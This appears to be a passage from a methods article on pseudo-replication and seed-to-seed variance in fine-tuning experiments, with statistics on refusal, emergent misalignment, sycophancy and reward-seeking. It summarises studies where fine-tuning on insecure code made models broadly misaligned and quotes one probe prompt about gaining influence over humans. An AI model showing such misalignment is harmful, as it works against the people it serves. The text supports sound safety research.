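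| Prompts per model | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | False positives from a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 70 | 10% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 159 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 22 | 223 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 215 | 232 | 89% |

The intraclass correlation here is 0.0009/0.21, or 0.0043, so the effective number of prompts can never exceed 233. The confidence interval in the last row is too narrow by a factor of almost 15, which supports Krishnamachari's warning that this mistake can put intervals off by more than a factor of ten. Collecting more data makes false positives more likely in this experiment, rather than less likely as it usually does, because the test becomes better at detecting a real difference between two models that has nothing to do with the method.

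Even if the standard deviation between runs is only 1 point, the test rejects the null hypothesis 8% of the time with 500 prompts and 29% of the time with 5,000.

A more precise prompt-level test makes false positives more common. If both models answer the same 500 prompts, the researcher can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes the variation in prompt difficulty from the comparison. Suppose this halves the sampling variance. The threshold for significance drops to 4.0 points, but the variation between training runs stays the same, so the false-positive rate rises from 27% to 39%.

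Training more models doesn't fix the test either if the researcher pools all their responses. With five runs per arm and 500 prompts per run, she would count 2,500 independent responses per arm. The correct variance and the one she uses both fall to a fifth of their single-run values, so the design effect is still 3.1 and the false positive rate is still 27%. The extra runs do make her estimate more accurate, and they would allow a valid test if her analysis took account of which run each response came from.

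### Why one run per arm allows no test

With five runs per arm, a different analysis can fix the problem. With one, no analysis can, just as nobody could separate a drug's effect from the natural difference between two mice. Apart from sampling error, the difference between two models is

(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>2</sub>) + (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>),

and the data fix only the sum. Suppose the model trained with the method gives harmful responses to 26% of prompts and the other to 31%. The method may have removed 5 points of harm in two equally lucky runs. It may have done nothing, with one run luckier than the other by 5 points. It may even add 2 points of harm, hidden by 7 points of luck. All three stories predict exactly the same responses, so a million more prompts would not favour one over another. A Bayesian model will produce an answer, but its answer about run-to-run variance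 will be whatever the analyst assumed at the start.

Medical statisticians have met the same design in trials that randomise whole hospitals. In a study in Thailand, one hospital offered usual care plus behavioural activation, a therapy for depression, and another offered usual care alone. Each recruited 41 older adults. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, object that the intervention is completely confounded with the hospital. The test has 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom, so there is no way to estimate from the data how much hospitals vary. They ask readers to treat the results as associations, not evidence of causation. A later commentary, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, calls the same design a fatal flaw in an exercise trial and says the journal must either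 correct the article or retract and replace it.

Two hospitals may have had different patients before a trial began, and subtracting their baseline scores removes some of that difference. In a fine-tuning experiment, both arms usually start from the same base model, so their baseline scores are identical. Chance differences between the arms arise during training, after the baseline is measured, so subtracting the baseline scores does not remove them.

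*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) has one training run per condition. Its methods section concludes that this rules out formal inference, describes every comparison as descriptive, and calls for at least five seeds. The paper also reports exploratory tests that treat the steps of one training run as observations, with a warning that successive steps are correlated. The same problem affects its confidence intervals, which come from resampling within a run. They reflect only the variation within one run, and a second run could lie well outside them.

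### Five runs counted as 105 observations

Pooling can also mislead researchers who did repeat their training. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned an agent that operates websites from screenshots, using clicks and keystrokes. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the untrained agent never clicked the "Remote" filter because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. They trained the agent to correct this mistake, repeated the training five times, and tested each model on 21 frames, which are screenshots from moments when a second AI model, used as a checker, recommended the correction. The score is the share of frames on which the trained agent made the correction.

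The five runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.53. Sahu and Pandey pooled the 5 × 21 = 105 results and used a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to measure how much the mean varies. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.63. A simple binomial formula for 105 independent trials gives the same limits, so the bootstrap in effect treated every frame as an independent trial.

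A reader can redo the calculation with the run as the unit. The sample standard deviation of the five scores is 0.39. (The published figure of 0.35 divides by five instead of four, the usual divisor for a sample.) The standard error of the mean is 0.39/√5 = 0.17, and with four degrees of freedom the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from 0.05 to 1.02. Capped at 1, the maximum possible rate, the interval is roughly five times as wide as the published one. An analysis of variance on the same scores gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.52 and a design effect of about 11, so the 105 results provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

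The same check on the other three corrections in the study shows when pooling matters. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published means and standard deviations and are cut off at 1.

| Correction | Mean of five runs | Pooled interval | *t* interval on runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the order is complete | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Click the right form field | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.35 to 1 |
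| Click the "Remote" filter | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.63 | 0.05 to 1 |
| Fill in a headline | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

The two methods agree almost exactly on the headline task, because the five runs differed no more than expected by chance with 28 frames per run, but they disagree badly on the two clicking tasks. Readers can't tell from the pooled intervals on which tasks the methods disagree.

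Sahu and Pandey argue that because all four pooled intervals exclude the untrained agent's rate, none of the corrections came from one lucky run. For the "Remote" filter, the untrained rate was 0.05, which is also the lower limit of the *t* interval, so this interval no longer clearly excludes it. Training can still teach the correction, since one trained model made it on 18 of 21 frames, compared with about 1 of 21 before training. How often training succeeds, and how well it works on average, is much less certain.

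The *t* interval is only approximate. It assumes that averages of five runs are roughly normal, but these scores are bounded by 0 and 1 and seem to fall into two groups. In Sahu and Pandey's ten runs, about 40% of the scores clustered near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The evidence for two peaks is only suggestive (a formal test gave *p* = 0.07). If there are two groups, five runs will all land in the same one about 9% of the time, and the *t* interval will then be narrow and probably miss the true mean. For the ten runs, Sahu and Pandey averaged the middle half of the scores and got 0.56, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.81 from resampling whole runs. That interval is three times as wide as the pooled interval from only five runs, but it excludes 0.05, so ten runs give better evidence than five that training helps on average.

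An earlier draft of the paper made this error. It reported 0 correct clicks out of 14 on this task and concluded that training could not teach the correction at all. If the 14 frames had been independent trials of the method, a score of zero would have ruled out any success rate above about 23%. Five later runs of the same update averaged 36% on the training frames and 53% on new ones. Sahu and Pandey withdrew the claim and now describe the zero as one draw from a quantity that varies widely between runs.

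They also calculated how such variation would affect comparisons when the improvement is the size other groups publish. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing one run per arm gets the direction of a 7.7-point improvement wrong between 33% and 44% of the time. These error rates apply only to methods whose runs vary as much as this one's, and nobody can tell from a single-run paper whether its method's runs do.

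### Repeated answers, paraphrases and steps of one task

Pseudo-replication can also occur below the level of the run, if a researcher counts several answers to one question, several wordings of one question, or several moments in one task as separate prompts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of analysing 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants.

Miller's formula for one finished model needs another term when a test repeats wordings as well as answers. With *q* questions, *v* wordings of each and *k* answers to each wording, the variance of the average score is

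*σ*<sub>Q</sub>²/*q* + *σ*<sub>V</sub>²/(*qv*) + *σ*<sub>S</sub>²/(*qvk*),

where the three variances are between questions, between wordings of one question, and between repeated answers to one wording. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of answers on average, its rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a researcher collects 50 answers to each of eight questions in a single wording. Treating the 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The correct figure is 5.6 if the claim extends to other questions of the same kind. Collecting 500 answers per question would cut the first figure to 0.6 and the second only to 5.3.

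The error matters more when the repeated measurements are more alike. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), a model answered opinion polls as 500 simulated people. Each person was defined by only four demographic attributes, so the 500 people produced between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and repeated answers to one prompt were nearly identical. Resampling prompts instead of people made the confidence intervals 1.6 to 3.5 times as wide, though none of the paper's conclusions changed. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reused its prompts more heavily, but the effect was smaller. It tested whether an earlier exchange makes a model more lenient when it checks answers, and used 50 such exchanges across 465 test items, about nine items each. Allowing for the reuse widened the main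 interval by a median of only 14%. By the design-effect formula, that corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.04, which means that results for items with the same earlier exchange were only slightly more alike than results for other items.

A small widening can still change a conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task such as writing insecure code. One of its test sets has 195 item identifiers but only 75 distinct prompts, because some items are paraphrases of others. Another part of the study has 5,200 generated answers to just eight questions. Nadaf uses the distinct prompt as the unit of analysis and, for some results that used the 195 identifiers, reports what happens when the 75 distinct prompts are used instead.

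In one of those results, restricting the directions in which the weights could move during fine-tuning lowered a measure of misalignment by 0.54 (*p* = 0.033) when Nadaf counted identifiers and by 0.65 (*p* = 0.052) when Nadaf counted prompts. The estimated effect grew because the average now weighted each prompt equally, but the result no longer passed the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence is nearly the same in both versions, so the loss of significance reflects the arbitrariness of that threshold as much as it reflects the method.

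The other affected result was a claim of no meaningful difference. Nadaf had tested whether one could edit out a misaligned disposition without equally damaging the model's ability to portray a bad character. With 195 identifiers, the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects fell within ±0.4 standard deviations, the range Nadaf had set in advance as negligible. With 75 prompts it did not, so Nadaf kept only the weaker claim that the test had found no difference. Pseudo-replication can therefore create false reassurance as well as false discoveries. A researcher who reports that a safety method does not reduce a model's usefulness relies on a narrow interval around zero, and counting paraphrases as independent makes that interval narrower than it should be.

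Agents add another source of dependence, because one attempt at a task produces a sequence of decisions. The 21 frames for the "Remote" filter came from six attempts. An agent that wrongly treats the filter as on at one step will often do so at the next, so one mistake can fill many frames. The agent fills in the form field only once per attempt, so that task's nine frames came from nine separate attempts and may contain more information than the 21. The six "Remote" attempts were also all at the same task and started from the same state of the website. Sahu and Pandey looked for a second clear example of the problem in three other tasks and found none, so their sample for a general claim about such mistakes is one task.

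Counting repeated frames as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow but doesn't in itself bias the average. If the frames come from an attempt that the model also trained on, the average is biased too. Sahu and Pandey recorded a score of 0.40 on the headline task from a single run on frames the model had trained on, but five runs on new attempts averaged 0.14.

Nadaf explains that an interval computed by resampling prompts, even with the right unit of resampling, covers variation between sets of questions but not between training runs. Nadaf therefore added a term for retraining when comparing a model trained on bad advice in four subjects with a merger of four models trained on one subject each. Estimating this term required training some of the models more than once. The average scores of repeat runs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats (a unit of log-probability), while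 the effect was 12.6 nats, so the term made little difference.

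## How much do repeated fine-tuning runs differ in safety behaviour?

The earlier example of a method with no effect assumed that harmful-response rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between training runs. Few experiments have measured this variation. In those that have, the gap between the highest and lowest runs of the same recipe ranges from about 0.2 points to 9 points or more, depending on the model, the training data and the behaviour. Repeated runs usually change a model's safety in the same direction, but the size of the change often differs.

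### Early studies of BERT

Researchers first measured this kind of variation in BERT, a Google language model that they adapted to each task by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of the large version of BERT on four tasks, all with the same settings. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer varied, and that layer held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 points on a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples, and 6.9 points on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has only 2,500. The best of 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model and setup.

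Some of that spread came from runs that failed outright, scoring no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced these failures to an optimisation fault in which the corrections to the model's lower layers shrink almost to nothing, so the model never learns the task. Smaller steps at the start of training, or longer training with small steps throughout, made the results much more stable. Many runs with only 1,000 examples failed, but almost none did when training continued for as many updates as on the full dataset, which is evidence against the usual explanation that small datasets cause the failures.

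Even with the failures fixed, runs with nearly the same error on the training data differed noticeably on new examples, and the differences can be much larger when the new examples are unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

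*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the 100 copies fall into two groups. One group uses sentence structure and the other mostly matches words, and each occupies its own region of low training error in the space of possible weights. Both solutions fit the training data about equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. This is a concern for safety researchers because they often fine-tune a model on one kind of data, such as ordinary instructions, and test it on another, such as requests for help with crime.

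Some of the apparent variation between runs comes from the choice of test questions. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different questions, so one can score higher on a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from true differences in accuracy, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two versions of BERT. For the smaller version, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. True differences between runs therefore explain about 7% of the variance in the smaller model's scores and 86% in the larger model's. Most studies of safety behaviour have too few runs to separate the two.

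### Harmful requests across five seeds

Fraser and colleagues measured this variation directly on harmful requests, using five seeds for each pairing of base model and dataset. Each test contained 440 requests. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. That is probably too high for a typical recipe, because this was the largest gap Fraser and colleagues found. They also measured it at temperature 0.7, where random sampling of the answers adds to the variation from training. If each answer independently had a 78% chance of complying, sampling alone would give each score a standard deviation of 2 points, and five scores would span 9 points or more about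 1% of the time. With 20 such sets of five at this temperature (four combinations of model and data, each at five epochs), the chance of at least one gap that large would be roughly one in five.

That calculation exaggerates the sampling noise, since a model almost always refuses some prompts and almost always complies with others. Still, the 9-point gap alone is modest evidence. The results at temperature 0 are cleaner because sampling adds no noise. Fraser and colleagues saw some variation between seeds at that setting too, but they call it substantial only where variation from seeds and sampling combines.

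The evidence about the direction of the effect is much stronger, because for every combination of base model and dataset, all five runs produced models considerably more harmful than the base model. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one training run could have concluded the opposite.

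The direction of the safety change differed when Fraser and colleagues changed the treatment. After one epoch of fine-tuning on its own answers to the Dolly questions, Llama-3.2-1B was safer than before, but further training made it slightly less safe than the base model. GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, also became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning, which would make this a different treatment.

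### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably emergent misalignment appears. Researchers first observed it in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second seed. Each trained model completed 240 sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times. An AI judge scored each model's 720 responses from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

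The study counted a model as misaligned on a seed if the insecure-code version scored significantly lower than the secure-code version. Two models met this criterion on both seeds and three on only one. The table gives the difference in average score between the two versions for these five models and one other. Positive numbers mean that the insecure code did more damage. The last column, newly calculated from the published p-values, tests whether the two seeds differ.

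| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Gap between seeds | Approximate *p* for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | +4.42 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.36 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | +1.21 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.19 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | +2.06 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | +2.29 (*p* = 0.010) | 0.95 | 0.49 |
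| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | +1.00 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.37 (*p* = 0.038) | 0.70 | 0.005 |

A result that is significant on only one seed doesn't prove that the seed decides whether a model becomes misaligned. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference on seed 100 was 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.51. If the standard error was similar on seed 200, the gap of 1.07 between the seeds has a standard error of about 0.72, and scoring noise alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. The runs may well differ, but the data don't establish it. The evidence is weaker still for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, where a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about half the time without any real difference.

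Runs can also differ in ways the labels don't show. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistent because both results are significant, yet it has the largest gap in the table. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct counts as unaffected, but it gives the clearest evidence that runs differ among the models for which a reader can do the calculation. On one seed the insecure-code version scored lower, and on the other it scored significantly higher. With 11 models, though, there is about a 5% chance that at least one would show a gap this unusual by luck.

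The published counts need a small correction. Schreiber and Goldstein report two consistent models, three inconsistent ones and six that never showed the effect, for a total of 11, but their summary table has seven unaffected models. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no effect on seed 100 (+0.07) and has no result for seed 200. It could not have qualified as consistent, so the share of models with consistent misalignment is two out of 11 rather than two out of 12.

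Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 updates of each run to see whether stopping early would prevent misalignment. For each run that ended up misaligned, they looked for the last safe step, the latest checkpoint at which the secure-code and insecure-code versions did not differ significantly. By then the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task, which suggests that misalignment appears late and that stopping early can often prevent it.

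| Model | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not misaligned at the end | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Not misaligned at the end | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Not misaligned at the end | 36 |

A developer who found step 24 safe in one run of Qwen3-235B and stopped the next run there could have trained it 12 steps too far. Early stopping therefore requires checking every run. The definition of a safe step is also generous, because a non-significant difference may still be real. With more responses per checkpoint, the test would detect smaller differences, and some of the safe steps would move earlier. Llama-3.1-70B on seed 100 narrowly missed the misaligned label, with a final p-value of 0.051.

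The seeds disagreed more sharply on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Schreiber and Goldstein describe some runs in which the model learns the coding task first and becomes less truthful later, so stopping early works, and others in which it becomes less truthful before it has learned much of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B each showed the first pattern on one seed and the second on the other. At its last safe step, Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of the task on seed 100 but 93% of it on seed 200. Schreiber and Goldstein leave open what determines the pattern. The differences between seeds suggest that it is at least partly chance in training, though noise near the significance threshold could also contribute.

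### Social stereotypes after training on style

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) tested whether a harmless change in a model's style had side effects. Han fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on 519 examples that taught it to answer briefly in Korean without lists or headings. Han then tested it on 8,139 questions about social groups that give too little information for an answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Over three runs, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The highest and lowest increases differ by about 0.7 points, which is more than the entire increase in the second run.

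Scoring noise does not explain that gap. When Han retested one of the models on the same hardware, its result moved by only 0.013 points. But the test questions come from 264 templates, and resampling whole templates gives confidence intervals that include zero for the second and third runs. All three models gave more stereotyped answers on these questions, but it is uncertain whether the second and third would do so on other questions of this kind.

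Han also trained three arms on the same prompts with different answers. The base model answered 18.6% of ambiguous questions instead of choosing "unknown", and the next table shows how that share changed after training.

| Answers in the training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
| Opening sentences of the original answers | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
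| Short answers in the new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

The base model, prompts and training settings were the same in every arm, yet the range in the last row is 20 times that in the first. If the results are roughly normally distributed across runs, a standard test for equal variances gives a p-value of about 0.006 for those two arms, or about 0.04 after correcting for choosing the most different of six pairs. The size of the ratio is very uncertain because each arm had only three runs. But a researcher who used the first arm to estimate run-to-run variance in the last could badly underestimate it.

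The answer rate rose in all three runs trained on the new-style answers and fell in all three trained on the original answers. The averages differ by 2.34 points. Han therefore has good evidence that the form of the training answers matters, though no single run gives a reliable estimate of how much.

### A 7.7-point range in accuracy

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek. Their base models wrote out their reasoning mostly in English or a mixture of scripts even when the question was in Greek, so a Greek user could not easily check it. The pair spent several weeks comparing training datasets by accuracy before they repeated one recipe with only the seed changed. The three runs of a Qwen model with 36 billion weights gave these results:

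| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2% | 68.7% | 76.4% |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any measured effect of data or training recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions that had already been written down. One comparison held up because it used 15 separately trained models instead of one per arm. In that comparison, a second phase of training on examples without reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.9 points.

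The low score on seed 43 didn't come from a general loss of ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed could make a model label true statements "unknown" much more often without affecting its performance on the other two kinds of logic item. In one case, the share of true statements it recognised fell from 84.7% to 17.3%. With two runs near 76% and one near 69%, the low score looks more like an occasional failure, as in the BERT experiments, than ordinary scatter, but three runs are too few to tell. They also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, 4.4 points with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7, assuming normally distributed scores.

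The language of the reasoning did not change between seeds. Some of this stability is automatic because a share of 1.00 is the maximum, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge. The typical length of the reasoning could vary, but stayed between 132 and 152 words. The three runs were therefore dependable for measuring whether a user can read the model's reasoning, but nearly useless for measuring small accuracy effects.

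### Refusal, sycophancy and reward-seeking

Two smaller experiments repeated training meant to improve refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes at up to 12 checkpoints. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and 8.0 on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some of the study's rates are close to zero and have little room to vary. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a single run would more reliably show how well refusal training blocks harmful answers than how often it makes a model refuse harmless questions.

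*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tests a defence against harmful fine-tuning and repeats its default recipe once. The refusal rate after an attack differed by 20 percentage points between the two runs. The test had only ten prompts, so this is a difference of two responses, which could easily come from sampling the answers at temperature 0.7. The paper lists a larger test set and averaging over seeds as the first improvements.

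Other studies that report several seeds keep the trained model fixed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), for example, resamples answers from the same models. At temperature 1.0, models switched between refusing and complying on 19.4% of prompts, compared with 7.8% at temperature 0.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others at the expense of the truth, by showing a model wrong answers from a simulated jury of peers. The model agreed with the jury 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50% of the time on three seeds. The jury's wrong answers differed between seeds, so the standard deviation of 1.9 points measures variation in the test.

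Evidence on reward-seeking, where a model pursues whatever its training rewards, is also thin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) bases its main results on one fine-tuning run per setting. It repeats one setting five times with different samples of training documents, and notes that this does not measure variation across optimiser seeds, models or settings. There also appear to be few published figures on run-to-run variation in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Results from ordinary fine-tuning may not apply there, because chance differences early in training change the answers that the model later learns from.

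### Why direction is more stable than magnitude

A single run can reliably show the direction of an effect but still misstate its size. If a treatment's average effect is twice the standard deviation between runs, and the runs are roughly normally distributed, about 98% of runs will show the right direction, but 62% will misstate the size of the effect by more than a quarter. Han's three increases in stereotyped answers fit this pattern. Their average is 2.3 times their standard deviation, and all three are positive, but the largest is more than twice the smallest.

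Schreiber and Goldstein's results also support the view that the direction of an effect is stable across runs. The two seeds agreed on the sign of the effect in nine of the 11 models with complete data, including all five that counted as misaligned on at least one seed. If each sign were a coin flip, nine or more pairs would agree only about 3% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule instead of the seed. They looked for runs that learned a narrow harmful task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. Agreement among only a few runs is weak evidence, though, because three runs would share a sign a quarter of the time even if each sign were a coin flip.

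Some effects are so large that run-to-run variation hardly matters. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests training that helps a model distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four runs of a new method scored between 0.770 and 0.790, while three runs of ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.619 and 0.635. One run of each would have been enough to identify the better method. The paper also repeats a later training stage from a single starting model, which it notes leaves out variation from the earlier stages. Similarly, nearly all the fine-tuning repeats described here start from one set of pretrained weights, so they exclude the variation between pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues studied.

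The direction of an effect is easiest to establish when a trained model is compared with its base model. Research on safety methods often compares one method with another, and the direction of that difference depends on the size of both effects. Suppose two methods reduce harmful responses by 20 and 17 points on average, each with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Almost every run of either method will show a reduction, but the worse method will appear better in 24% of comparisons that use one run of each.

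## Which source of randomness matters most: the training seed, the data or the pretraining run?

Most of the repeated runs described so far changed only the fine-tuning seed. A few studies also drew new training data or used another pretraining run, so these sources of variation can be compared. The largest source differs between studies, partly because they measured different behaviours, but none of them supports treating the fine-tuning seed as the only source that matters.

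### How a design splits variance by source

An experiment can separate sources of variation if it repeats each random step while holding the earlier steps fixed. Suppose a researcher pretrains three base models on each of several datasets, then fine-tunes every base model twice. This design is nested. Write a model's score as

*y* = *μ* + *D*<sub>d</sub> + *P*<sub>dp</sub> + *F*<sub>dpf</sub>,

where *μ* is the overall average, *D*<sub>d</sub> is the effect of dataset *d*, *P*<sub>dp</sub> is the effect of pretraining run *p* on that dataset, and *F*<sub>dpf</sub> is the effect of fine-tuning run *f* on that base model. Each effect has its own variance.

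The researcher estimates these variances in order, starting with the fine-tuning run. Two models with the same base model differ only in *F*, so half the average squared difference between their scores estimates *σ*<sub>F</sub>². Suppose this is 4. Averaging each pair gives one score per base model, and within a dataset those scores have variance *σ*<sub>P</sub>² + *σ*<sub>F</sub>²/2. If that is 9, then *σ*<sub>P</sub>² is 7. The dataset averages have variance *σ*<sub>D</sub>² + *σ*<sub>P</sub>²/3 + *σ*<sub>F</sub>²/6, and if that is 15, then *σ*<sub>D</sub>² is 12. The total variance is 23, of which the dataset accounts for 52%, the pretraining run for 30% and the fine-tuning run for 17%.

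A crossed design might combine three datasets with eight seeds in a grid of 24 runs. Differences between the datasets' averages reflect the data, and those between the seeds' averages reflect the seeds. The remaining variation, called the residual, contains both hardware noise and any effect that a seed has on one dataset but not on another, and one run per combination isn't enough to separate them.

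The seed component of a crossed design therefore measures only whether a given seed, say seed 3, tends to give a good result whatever the data. There is no particular reason to expect a seed that shuffles one dataset into a lucky order to do the same for another, so this component can be small even when luck in training matters a lot.

### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues used a nested design to study refusals. They took 75 base models, each with 1 billion weights, from DataDecide, the public collection mentioned earlier. It has three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, which are pretraining corpora with their own sources and filtering. They gave each base model the same safety training with two post-training seeds, which made 150 models. The seed changed only the order of the examples.

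They tested every model on 3,212 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. For each prompt, they calculated each model's non-refusal rate, the share of its 20 responses that were not refusals. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models to see whether two models fail on the same prompts.

Twenty responses measure each rate only roughly, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divide the observed correlation by √(*ρ*<sub>a</sub>*ρ*<sub>b</sub>), where *ρ*<sub>a</sub> and *ρ*<sub>b</sub> are the reliabilities of the two models. A model's reliability is the correlation between the rates from one half of its responses and those from the other half, adjusted upwards because the full set is twice as large. In one data recipe, copies of the same base model had an observed correlation of 0.930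 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984. The averages over all 25 data recipes were:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| A data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither a pretraining run nor a data recipe | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

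A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. The pattern of failures is specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. For one model from each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues picked the run whose other model had the most similar pattern, and they were right all 75 times.

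Correlations don't measure how often a model fails overall. To study that, Chang and colleagues split the variance of the models' average non-refusal rates, with quite different results. The table compares the two splits. The middle column is a new calculation from the correlations. It assumes that the models vary about equally from prompt to prompt and that the effects are additive, so the correlation between two models equals the share of variation they have in common. It excludes the 78% of variation that all the models share, which arises because some requests are easier to refuse than others.

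| Source | Share of the differences in which prompts a model fails on | Share of the variance in how often it fails (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% (12% to 70%) |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% (16% to 59%) |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% (11% to 37%) |

Apart from the pattern of failures that all models share, the pretraining run largely determines which prompts a model fails on. For the average failure rate, the data recipe has the largest estimated share of the variance, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The post-training repeats only reordered the same safety examples, so the post-training share would probably be larger if each repeat had also used newly drawn ones.

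These differences are large enough to mislead a researcher who compares pretraining datasets. The rate measured on a single model estimates the average for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, while the recipes' own averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues used one model per recipe, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order given by the averages of all six models. Using three base models per recipe, with one post-training run each, lowers the standard error to 1.99 points. If the recipes' averages are roughly normally distributed, that would reduce the reversals to about one in six.

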